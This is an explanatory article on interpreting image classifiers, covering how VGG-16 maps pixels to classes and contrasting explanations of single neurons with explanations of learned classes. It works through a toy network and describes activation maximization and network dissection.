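# Explaining single neurons and explaining learned classes in image classifiers

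## How an image classifier turns pixels into a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "airliner". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them on labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network's rule for "ski resort" is spread over millions of weights rather than written by a programmer, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Some try to establish what a single neuron, one of the network's smallest parts, does. Others study whole classes and try to establish what the network treats as a ski resort. Both groups need to know how the network gets from pixels to a class, which is easiest to follow in a specific network.

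*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a family of classifiers that differ mainly in their number of layers. VGG-16, the member with 16 layers of weights, has about 138 million adjustable numbers. It is old and small by 2026 standards, but its design is simple.

### From pixels to the last hidden layer

A computer represents a colour photograph as a block of numbers. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision*, gives the block's size as height × width × 3, because each pixel needs a number each for red, green and blue. VGG-16 takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and the only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel.

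A layer is a step in the chain that takes the numbers from the step before and computes new ones. The first 13 layers of VGG-16 are convolutional, meaning that each slides a small window, 3 by 3 positions in size, over the whole image. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so one set of weights detects one pattern wherever it occurs in the photograph. If the pattern moves, the response moves with it, as the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. Each set of weights produces its own map of responses, called a channel. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 sets of weights and therefore 64 channels.

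Each later convolutional layer does the same thing to the channels of the layer before it. Five pooling steps along the way keep only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height of the maps. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512. A larger part of the photograph can also influence each number in the later layers. Two stacked 3 by 3 layers cover a patch of 5 by 5 positions, three cover 7 by 7, and pooling widens the patch further. The last convolutional layer produces 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions each.

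*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a convolutional layer as a cube in which two axes give the position in the image and the third runs through the channels. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, and its value for a given image is the neuron's activation. Counted this way, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 neurons in 512 channels. Since all the neurons in a channel apply the same weights, researchers often try to explain the whole channel, and many call the channel a "neuron". The word "unit" covers both, since it means any part of the network that gives one number per input or one number per image position. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses it in the second sense and writes a_u(x, p) for the output of unit u at position p of image x.

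The last pooling step outputs 25,088 numbers, which pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every number in the previous layer, so these units no longer correspond to particular positions in the image. The second of these layers is the last hidden layer, meaning the last layer before the output, and it represents the photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers.

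### From the last hidden layer to a probability

The output layer has one unit per class. If h stands for the list of 4,096 activations, the output unit for class j computes

o_j = w_j · h + b_j

where w_j is a list of 4,096 weights belonging to that class and b_j is a constant. In words, the unit multiplies each hidden activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds the constant. The result is the class's logit, its raw score. A logit can be negative or larger than 1, and the logits of all the classes add up to nothing in particular, so a final step, softmax, turns them into probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the formula as

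p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

that is, take the exponential of each logit and divide by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "ski resort" and "hotel", and a photograph produces logits of 2.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, which sum to 9.04. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.82 for "ski resort" and 0.18 for "hotel". Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probabilities, because with two classes the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, here 1.5. That difference is the logarithm of the odds, 0.82 to 0.18, which is where the word "logit" comes from.

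The probability of "ski resort" can rise because the network detected more evidence for a ski resort, or because it detected less evidence for a hotel while the ski resort logit stayed the same. An explanation of a class's probability can therefore differ from an explanation of its logit.

### What training fixes

Before training, the weights are largely random. Each training photograph has a label, the name of a class. The training procedure turns the label into a list with a 1 for the named class and a 0 for every other class, then compares this list with the network's probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the label is "ski resort" and 1.70 if it is "hotel". The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would alter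 the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next photographs.

Dive into Deep Learning shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If the label is "ski resort", the slopes are −0.18 for the ski resort and +0.18 for the hotel, so the step pushes the first logit up and the second down equally.

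The labels tie each output unit to a class name, though the network's version of the class may differ from what people mean by the name. Swapping the labels "ski resort" and "hotel" throughout the training data would also swap the meanings of the two output units. No label refers to a hidden unit, such as channel 150 of the last convolutional layer, and the loss affects that channel only through the channel's influence on the logits. If someone swapped two channels in a hidden layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network would still compute the same thing. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that corresponding neurons might have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of the same design. A hidden unit may still match something a person would name, but researchers have to discover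 that by experiment.

ImageNet is one of two photograph collections that supply the labels in much of this research. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. The version in general use has 1,000 object classes, including 120 dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training photographs. Its makers gathered candidates from image search engines, paid online workers to check whether each one showed the intended object, and kept those on which a convincing majority agreed. They then checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five errors. Each photograph has only one label, however many things it shows, so a picture of a crowded workbench can be correctly labeled "screwdriver" even though the label leaves out most of what is in it.

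Places365 has 365 classes of scene and 1,803,460 training photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) describe in *Places* how they built it, again with search engines and paid workers. Their account shows that scenes have vaguer boundaries than objects. Workers filed canyons and buttes under "mountain", and some photographs fall halfway between a field and a forest. The researchers also merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort", so the class called "ski resort" was a little broader than its name before any network was trained on it. To learn the Places365 classes, VGG-16 needs only one design change, an output layer with 365 units instead of 1,000.

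### Reading and altering the inside

Anyone with a network's weights can compute every activation for any photograph, and can also overwrite activations to see what changes in the rest of the network.

Researchers usually explain parts of a network in terms of attributes that people understand, such as "stripes" or "snow". An attribute may correspond to a concept direction, a weighted combination of a layer's units that tracks the attribute, rather than to any single unit. If h is the list of the layer's activations and v is the list of weights, the combination is the number v · h. For a "stripes" direction, this number should be high for photographs with stripes and low for those without. A single unit is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

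A linear probe is one way to find out what a layer's activations contain. Alain and Bengio leave the network unchanged and train a separate classifier, made up only of weighted sums and softmax, on the activations of one layer. On ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network that others had trained on ImageNet, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of held-out photographs. The error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers and fell after almost every later block, reaching 31 per cent after the last.

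Probes are more accurate on later layers, even though no layer can add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked. Later layers put the information in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information but which nobody could read quickly enough to escape the lion. They add that the loss acts directly only on the last layer, and that the improvement in the middle layers is a by-product. Probes can also be trained on labels other than the network's own classes. For example, the weights of a probe trained to separate striped from unstriped photographs are a candidate direction for the concept of stripes.

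A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any one photograph. Researchers use it because single neurons often respond to several concepts, while the numbers in the longer list are often easier to interpret, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*.

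A probe can show that a layer contains information, but testing whether the network uses it requires intervening on the network. The basic method is ablation, which means forcing a unit's output to zero, leaving everything else as it was, and measuring what changes. Bau and colleagues do this without retraining the network afterwards. This matters because earlier work on shrinking networks had shown that a network can lose many units and recover its overall accuracy if it is retrained, which would hide what the missing units had been doing.

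A researcher can calculate by hand how ablating a unit in the last hidden layer changes the logits. Suppose that in the two-class example one hidden unit has an activation of 3, with a weight of 0.4 towards "ski resort" and 0.1 towards "hotel". Ablating it subtracts 1.2 from the first logit and 0.3 from the second, leaving 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of "ski resort" drops from 0.82 to 0.65. For a unit in an earlier layer, the researcher has to run the altered network, because the unit's output passes through further layers that each set negative results to zero.

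### Newer kinds of network

Most of the research on neurons and classes in image classifiers used convolutional networks. These are still in wide use, but vision transformers and image-text models are now common too. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and processes them together. Each of its units gives one number per patch and can draw on the whole photograph from the first layer on. An image-text model learns to match photographs with written descriptions. It typically has no output unit for each class, and scores a class by comparing the photograph with the class's name.

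### One prediction or the general behaviour

Explaining a classifier can mean explaining a single prediction, such as why the network called this photograph a boat, or explaining its general behaviour, such as what it treats as a boat across all the photographs it might receive. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) reserve the word "explanation" for the first and call the second "interpretation". Few other writers follow this usage, and the labels "local" and "global" are more common.

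The typical answer to the first question is a heatmap, a copy of the photograph in which colour marks the pixels that counted most towards the decision. One popular method measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in each pixel. Montavon and colleagues point out that this shows what would make a picture more or less like a car. Explaining why the classifier labelled it a car requires a method that divides the score itself among the pixels.

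A typical answer to the second question is a prototype, an image that a computer constructs to represent the class as the network has learned it. But a class can take several quite different forms, and then no single prototype represents it fully.

Explaining why a network classified individual photographs as it did does not by itself explain what it has learned about a class. For example, a heatmap that highlights the snow in one photograph of a ski resort may be accurate about that photograph, but it does not show whether the network would recognise the same village in July or call any snowy car park a ski resort. To find out, someone has to test the network on such photographs. Similarly, explaining why a hidden unit was active on one photograph does not establish what the unit responds to in general.

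## The two questions: what a neuron does and what a class has become

General behaviour can mean the behaviour of one part of a network or of the whole, and the two need different explanations. Someone who knows what channel 150 responds to may know nothing about how the network recognises ski resorts, and it is possible to predict which photographs the network will call ski resorts without ever having looked at that channel.

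Let a_k(x) denote the activation of hidden unit k on image x. The neuron question has two parts. The first is which images make a_k(x) high and which leave it low. The second is how the unit affects the output, that is, what the logits would be if the unit had some other activation z while every other unit in its layer kept its own. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls answers to the first part "input-based" explanations and answers to the second "output-based" explanations. Most published neuron explanations are input-based, but according to the paper, an ideal one would cover both parts, perhaps in different words.

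Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the images that produce its lower activations often look quite different. A researcher who inspects only the ten images that activate a neuron most may therefore correctly identify what they have in common and still miss most of the neuron's effect.

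The class question concerns the network's output. The network assigns image x to class c when the logit o_c(x) is larger than every other logit. The question is which images meet that condition, including images the network has not yet been shown, and what in them makes them meet it. The answer is the class concept, which is what the trained classifier treats as making an image a member of the class. It need not mention any hidden unit. In principle, a researcher could learn much of this by feeding in photographs and recording the outputs, without examining the network's internals. Montavon and colleagues restrict themselves to this kind of "functional" understanding, as opposed to a "mechanistic" one. A researcher cannot pose the neuron question in terms of inputs and outputs alone, because the unit's activation is not part of the output.

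Surveys often sort explanations by breadth instead. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of one image (local), of a class of images (semi-local) and of the model's whole decision logic regardless of class (global). This scale has a level for classes, but neurons fit it awkwardly. An explanation of what a hidden unit responds to is broad in that it covers images of every class, but narrow in that it covers only one small component of the model.

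### The target and the vocabulary

The word "concept" makes the two questions easy to confuse. Montavon and colleagues use it for the learned class they want to explain. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work published from 2017 to July 2023, use it for the attributes that do the explaining. They describe four kinds, with examples from a bird classifier. The first is an attribute that people define, such as a beak, and the second is a cluster of similar samples that the network has formed itself, such as green birds. The third is a training image, or part of one, that the network stores as a representative example, and the fourth is a phrase from a written description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers".

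Other writers use "concept" in further senses. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use "concept", "explanation" and "description" interchangeably for a piece of text about a unit. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) define a "neuron concept" as the set of image patches that activate the neuron most strongly. "Prototype" also has more than one meaning. Montavon and colleagues use it for an image that a computer constructs to represent a class, while Poeta and colleagues use it for a stored piece of training data.

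The target of an explanation is whatever needs explaining, such as a neuron, a class or a single prediction. A describing concept is a human-understandable attribute, such as "stripes", used to explain the target. The same word can fill either role. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with 1,197 labels for describing hidden units. The labels range from colours and textures to whole scenes, so a scene name can describe a unit in one study and be the class under investigation in another.

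"The network has learned the concept of snow" can mean at least three things: some hidden unit is active when snow is present, a probe can recover the presence of snow from a whole layer, or snow affects which class the network chooses. A researcher could establish any one of these without the others.

### Beaks and parrots

Poeta and colleagues sort concept-based explanations into three types, again using birds.

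A class-concept relation links a describing concept to an output class. An example is the rule "Beak → Parrot", which means that the network classified the image as a parrot because a beak was present. The relation can also be a number that gives the beak's importance for the class. Both forms explain the class, so they address the class question, but they seldom answer it completely. Read literally, the rule would make every bird with a beak a parrot, so it couldn't separate parrots from other birds in a classifier whose images all show birds. A fuller explanation would have to include the shape of the beak, the other attributes that matter, and how they combine.

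A node-concept association explains a hidden node by tying it to a describing concept, for example by finding the node that is most active on pictures of beaks. This evidence shows coactivation, meaning that the node is active when the describing concept is present. It addresses the input half of the neuron question but leaves the output half open, since a node could respond reliably to beaks and barely influence the parrot logit.

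A concept visualization highlights the parts of an image that best represent a concept. It explains the concepts used to describe neurons and classes, rather than the neurons or classes themselves. For example, if the network has formed a cluster of image patches with no obvious name, a reader can't interpret a relation between "cluster 12" and "parrot" without seeing the patches. Poeta and colleagues note that concept visualizations often accompany one of the other two types of explanation.

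### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a scene classifier has two classes, "ski resort" and "forest", and only three units in its last hidden layer. Their activations are s for snow, t for trees and b for buildings, and each runs from 0 to 1. The output units compute

logit(ski resort) = 3s + t + b − 3

logit(forest) = −2s + 4t − b − 1

Softmax then turns the two logits into probabilities. The results for six settings of the hidden units are:

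| Photograph | s | t | b | Ski resort logit | Forest logit | Probability of ski resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy village with some trees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 92% |
| The same, with the snow unit set to zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Snowy forest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Bare snowfield | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Snowy street without trees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 99% |
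| Summer forest | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1% |

To answer the neuron question for s, a researcher would show the network many photographs with and without snow and check that s follows the snow rather than, say, brightness. The researcher can then read the unit's effect on the output from the weights. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the ski resort logit and subtracts 2 from the forest logit, so the gap between them changes by 5 regardless of the other units' values. In the snowy village, this raises the probability of "ski resort" from 8 to 92 per cent. The researcher would conclude that s detects snow, and that snow counts for ski resort and against forest.

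Answering the class question requires all three units. The ski resort logit is positive only when 3s + t + b is more than 3. Trees and buildings together contribute at most 2, so a photograph without snow can't exceed 3, while in full snow any trace of trees or buildings is enough. This leads to the finding that "a ski resort is snow plus trees or buildings".

That describes the logit accurately, but the network assigns images by comparing logits, so what it treats as a ski resort depends partly on the other classes available. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the network chooses "ski resort" whenever 5s + 2b is more than 3t + 2. Trees add 1 to the ski resort logit but 4 to the forest logit, so on balance they count against "ski resort". The bare snowfield has a ski resort logit of zero, yet the network gives "ski resort" a 95 per cent probability because the forest logit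 is so low. If the designers added a third class called "glacier", the network might well assign the snowfield to it, even with the three hidden units and the weights of the ski resort unit unchanged.

"This unit detects snow" and "a ski resort is snow plus trees or buildings" are different findings because either can change while the other stays true. If someone retrained the output layer and it gave s a weight of zero for both classes, s would still detect snow, and snow would no longer have anything to do with ski resorts. Going the other way takes a little algebra. Replace the snow and tree units with two new ones, u = s + t and v = s − t, and change the output weights to match:

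logit(ski resort) = 2u + v + b − 3

logit(forest) = u − 3v − b − 1

Every photograph gets the same logits as before, so the class concept is unchanged. But the snow detector is gone. The unit u responds to snow and trees alike, and v is high for snow without trees and negative for trees without snow.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues did much the same to a real classifier. They used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, which they had trained on scenes. A random rotation replaced each of the layer's 256 channels with a blend of all 256. The number of different concepts that matched some single channel then fell by 80 per cent. This loses no information, since the later layers can undo the rotation. As a check, the researchers also retrained the later layers of a Places365 network from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent on the original channels and 51.7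 per cent on the rotated ones. A layer can therefore support the same classification with far fewer units that anyone can name.

The two findings affect each other when a researcher builds a class description out of unit labels. Suppose the snow unit responds just as strongly to white sand. Under the same formulas, a treeless street of beach hotels has s = 1 and b = 1, and the network classifies it as a ski resort with 99 per cent probability. The class description "snow plus trees or buildings" is then wrong because the unit was mislabelled "snow".

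### Targets that are hard to place

The class "ski resort" has a single output unit, and researchers have often treated such units as neurons. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, for example, write of a "grocery store class neuron" and study it with activation maximization, the same technique they use for any other neuron. In this technique, a computer adjusts an image step by step until a chosen quantity is as large as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists the quantities one can choose, including a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a class logit and a class probability, and the method works the same way for hidden units and classes.

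The two questions still differ. A researcher studying a hidden unit is looking for a name for it, whereas an output unit has had one since training began. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use this difference to compare ways of scoring neuron explanations. They treat final-layer neurons as cases where the right answer is known, and check whether each scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. The best method, correlation, averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The class name is a reasonable stand-in for the truth in their comparison, but it is only a starting point for finding out what the class has become, since the images the network labels as ski resorts may include beach hotels. As the snowfield shows, one output unit also does not determine by itself which images the network assigns to the class.

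It is harder to tell which question a concept direction belongs to, because a direction can stand for an attribute or for a class, and its form is the same in both cases. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a direction that responds most strongly to a black and white mosaic. In the toy network, the direction (u + v)/2 still represents snow after the mixing. The ski resort logit is also a direction, with weights 3, 1 and 1 on snow, trees and buildings, plus a constant.

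The features that a sparse autoencoder finds, which are the entries in its longer list of numbers, raise the same difficulty from inside the network. *SALVE* (2025) reports features in a vision transformer that respond mainly to one class, such as "Church" or "English springer". *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looks for features that cover a whole family of ImageNet classes. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested several autoencoder designs on the same activations, using a set of ten classes. With one design, the tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump classes each had a single feature that was active on all of the class's pictures and on no others. The other designs matched the classes less well.

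DINOv2, the network in that last experiment, learns from photographs without labels and has no output unit for springers, so the feature matches a label that people supplied rather than a class the network learned. If someone trained a classifier on top of DINOv2, its springer class might rely on that feature, on several others, or on the grass in the background. *Line of Sight* (2025) comes closer to testing what a class relies on. It starts from directions that push a model of images and text towards one ImageNet class and away from another, and rebuilds them from sparse autoencoder features. About 20 features pushed the model roughly as well as the original direction did. In that model, at least, a class seems to be made up of a modest number of features rather than a single one.

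*NeurFlow* uses groups of neurons. For each class, Cao and colleagues build a tree with the class's output neuron at the root. They collect the image patches that activate this neuron most, then look in the layer below for the few neurons whose removal would change that set of patches most. Testing every combination of neurons would take too long, so they estimate each lower neuron's importance from how the upper neuron's activation varies with it. They repeat this layer by layer and group neurons that respond to similar patches.

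The tree is made of neurons, but it explains a class, and its labels are based on patches from photographs that the network assigned to that class. A neuron that responds to snow in ski resorts and to white fur in polar bears would therefore appear in the ski resort tree as a snow neuron. That label fairly describes what the neuron does for ski resorts, but not what it responds to in general.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use the broadest definition of a unit: any scalar function of the network's input, meaning any function that gives one number per image. This includes neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features, as well as the ski resort logit, its probability, and the difference between the ski resort and forest logits.

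Because "unit" covers all of these, the distinction rests on how the researcher picks out the target and what a mismatch means, rather than on the target's size or position in the network. A researcher picks out a hidden unit, a direction or a feature by its place or construction in the network, then looks for words that fit. If a unit labelled "snow" also responds to sand, the label is wrong and the researcher should change it. A class comes with a name whose meaning does not depend on the network. If the classifier puts beach hotels in the class "ski resort", renaming the class "ski resorts and beach hotels" would describe the network accurately, but the classifier would still be making a mistake. A hidden unit cannot be mistaken in this way, because no label specified what it should respond to.

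Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the exact quantity a claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand. Their paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, is mainly about language models, where a question such as "What does this head do?", about one component of the model, leaves the estimand unstated. The paper also separates claims that two things go together from claims that changing one would change the other, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger. Both kinds of claim can be made about neurons and about classes. For a neuron, one can observe that s is high on snowy photographs, or set s to zero and see how the logits change. For a class, one can observe that most of its photographs contain snow, or paint the snow out of a photograph and see whether its assigned class changes.

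### The explanatory object as a hypothesis

A researcher who wants to explain a class must still choose which parts of the network to explain it with. The candidates are single neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder features, groups, or circuits in which several components work together. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states that an analysis is doomed if it makes wrong assumptions about the network's basic units. For example, studying neurons one at a time will not be illuminating if the network stores information in directions that do not line up with them.

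Much of the field has responded by shifting its focus from neurons to "features". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this shift and uses the term for any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. The reason for the shift is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a further reason for vision models. Explaining a network neuron by neuron assumes that it has no more features than units, but many researchers now think it represents far more, as directions nearly at right angles to one another.

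Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, object to having any default. Researchers usually start with a favoured object, get promising results, and then assume that the phenomenon is organised at the level where their method happened to work. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should test their choice of object like any other empirical hypothesis.

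Their evidence is mixed. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read the details of a task from the activity of a population of neurons after excluding every neuron individually selective for those details. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity has sometimes been a poor guide to how much the task depends on that unit. Yet Bau and colleagues found units in image networks that people could interpret, and manipulating those units changed the network's behaviour, so the single neuron is sometimes a good choice. The rotation experiment also supports that choice for that layer of AlexNet, because blending the neurons removed 80 per cent of the matches, which should not have happened if neurons were no better than arbitrary directions.

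Hu and colleagues name two constraints on the choice of level, so researchers don't have to search every possible one. The first is the phenomenon, which the researcher has to specify precisely enough to know what kind of organisation an explanation must capture. Explaining why the network calls snowy villages ski resorts may need different parts of the network from explaining why it confuses ski resorts with forests. The second is evidence from neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective unit should ask whether the rest of the layer could do the job without it, and one who finds a pattern across many units should ask whether a few of them are enough.

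The hypothesis that single neurons are the right objects holds in the original version of the toy network, where silencing s removes only the influence of snow. It fails in the mixed version, where silencing u removes neither snow nor trees because v still carries both. In the gap between the logits, the weight of snow in favour of "ski resort" only drops from 5 to 4, and the weight of trees against it rises from 3 to 4. A researcher would have to work with directions to remove snow alone. The class concept is identical in both versions, so studying it alone could not have revealed which objects to use.

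Hu and colleagues advise revisiting the choice at the end of a study to see what has stayed stable. For instance, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same network, the individual features may differ while the larger subspaces they occupy recur. The subspace is then a safer basis for an explanation. Hu and colleagues also stress that sparse autoencoder features are only one way to divide up a network's activity, which counts against treating them as the new default.

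Their argument applies to the parts used in an explanation. A class is not a hypothesis in that sense, because the designers put it on the list, but the claim that the network has one class concept for each class name is a hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the grocery store neuron has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront, which look nothing alike. If the network recognises them through separate groups of units, silencing the group that responds to produce should make it miss the produce but still recognise storefronts.

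## What a single neuron responds to

A hidden unit has no label, so a researcher who wants to describe one starts from the images that make its activation high. The simplest way to find them is to run a collection of photographs through the network and keep the few with the highest activations. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that the researcher then has to decide how many photographs to keep and work out what they have in common, and that it is hard to tell which part of a photograph the unit responded to. If all the top photographs show an airplane against the sky, the unit may respond to airplanes, to sky, or only to the two together.

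### Constructing an image that activates a unit

Erhan and colleagues proposed constructing an image instead of searching for one. Their method, activation maximization, looks among all possible images x for

x* = arg max a_k(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a_k(x) is the activation of unit k, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without the limit on ‖x‖, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

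A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels, so the image that activates it most is a scaled copy of its weights. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two pixels. Among images with ‖x‖ = 1, the sum is largest when the pixels are 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

Later layers have no such shortcut, so the computer uses gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the permitted size, and repeats until the activation stops rising. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

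Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so different starting images could lead to different results. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's pattern to the other units in the layer, it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

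The method does not transfer directly to large classifiers. According to *Feature Visualization*, plain gradient ascent on such a network produces an image full of fine noise, which activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. The cause is not fully understood, but part of it seems to be that pooling, and convolutions that skip positions, create a chequerboard pattern in the gradient.

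Researchers therefore add a penalty for unnatural images, a step known as regularization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the new objective as

x* = arg max [a_k(x) − R(x)]

where R(x) is large when x lacks some property of natural photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes three families of regularization. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses another model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic images, but it can be unclear how much of an image comes from the unit under study and how much from the model of photographs.

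Nguyen and colleagues also chose their starting images deliberately. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 photographs or patches that activated it most, from a set of 50,000 photographs, and grouped them by the activations they produced in the unit's layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and started gradient ascent from each average. The resulting images for a single unit differed from one another at every layer, and more so in later layers. The agreement among the images from Erhan and colleagues' nine random starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing, at least in a large network.

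*Feature Visualization* gets variety in another way, by constructing several images at once with a reward for differences between them. For one unit, a single constructed image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The varied images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. The reward for variety can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

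Constructed images are meant to separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. This assumes that the network processes a constructed image much as it processes a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested that assumption on the output units of Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier, because the class of each output unit is known. They constructed an image for each unit and compared the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the constructed crocodile image differed from those for crocodile photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. They became more similar to those for crocodile photographs only in the last third.

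Geirhos and colleagues also found 156 channels in ResNet-50, or 0.69 per cent of the total, that stayed at zero on every ImageNet training photograph. The images made by activation maximization for these channels looked as orderly as those for active ones. Such an image is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the unit, to be checked against photographs as with the fur.

### Matching a unit to a named concept

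Network dissection uses photographs to measure what a neuron responds to, rather than relying on a researcher's visual judgment. Bau and colleagues applied it to a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes from Places365.

For each unit u, they first found the threshold t_u that its activation exceeds at only 1 per cent of positions, counted over all the photographs. The positions above the threshold make up the unit's active region. A second network, trained to outline things in photographs, then marked where each of 1,825 describing concepts appears. These include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. If s_c(x, p) is 1 where concept c is present at position p of photograph x, and 0 elsewhere, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union:

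IoU(u, c) = P[s_c(x, p) = 1 and a_u(x, p) > t_u] / P[s_c(x, p) = 1 or a_u(x, p) > t_u]

The probabilities are computed over all positions in photographs that the network did not train on. Suppose these photographs have a million positions. The unit is active at 10,000 of them by construction. If lamps cover 6,000 positions and the unit is active at 4,000 of those, the two regions together cover 12,000 positions, and the IoU is 4,000 / 12,000, or 33 per cent.

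Bau and colleagues name each unit after the concept with the highest IoU. One of the 1,825 concepts always scores highest, even for a unit that responds to nothing nameable, so they excluded matches with an IoU below 4 per cent from their list of concepts.

The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, so matches to whole objects become more common towards the end of the network.

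Unit 150 of the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The network had no "airplane" label in training, although photographs in training classes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" sometimes contain airplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They counted a photograph as an airplane if the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it. This rule separated the two airplane classes from the other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

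The highest possible IoU is low for many concepts, so a score of 9.0 per cent is not necessarily a failure. The active region always covers 1 per cent of positions. If sky covered 20 per cent, a unit that responded only to sky could overlap with at most a twentieth of it, which would limit its IoU to 5 per cent. The last convolutional layer also has only 14 by 14 positions, too few to trace an airplane's outline. A unit that responded only to tails would also miss the rest of each airplane.

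Suppose that airplanes also cover 1 per cent of positions. An IoU of 9.0 per cent then implies that about 17 per cent of the unit's active region lies on airplanes, compared with 1 per cent for a region placed at random. So the IoU can be low even when the association is strong. The other 83 per cent of the active region lies elsewhere, and the score is the same whether that is the sky just around an airplane or an unrelated object.

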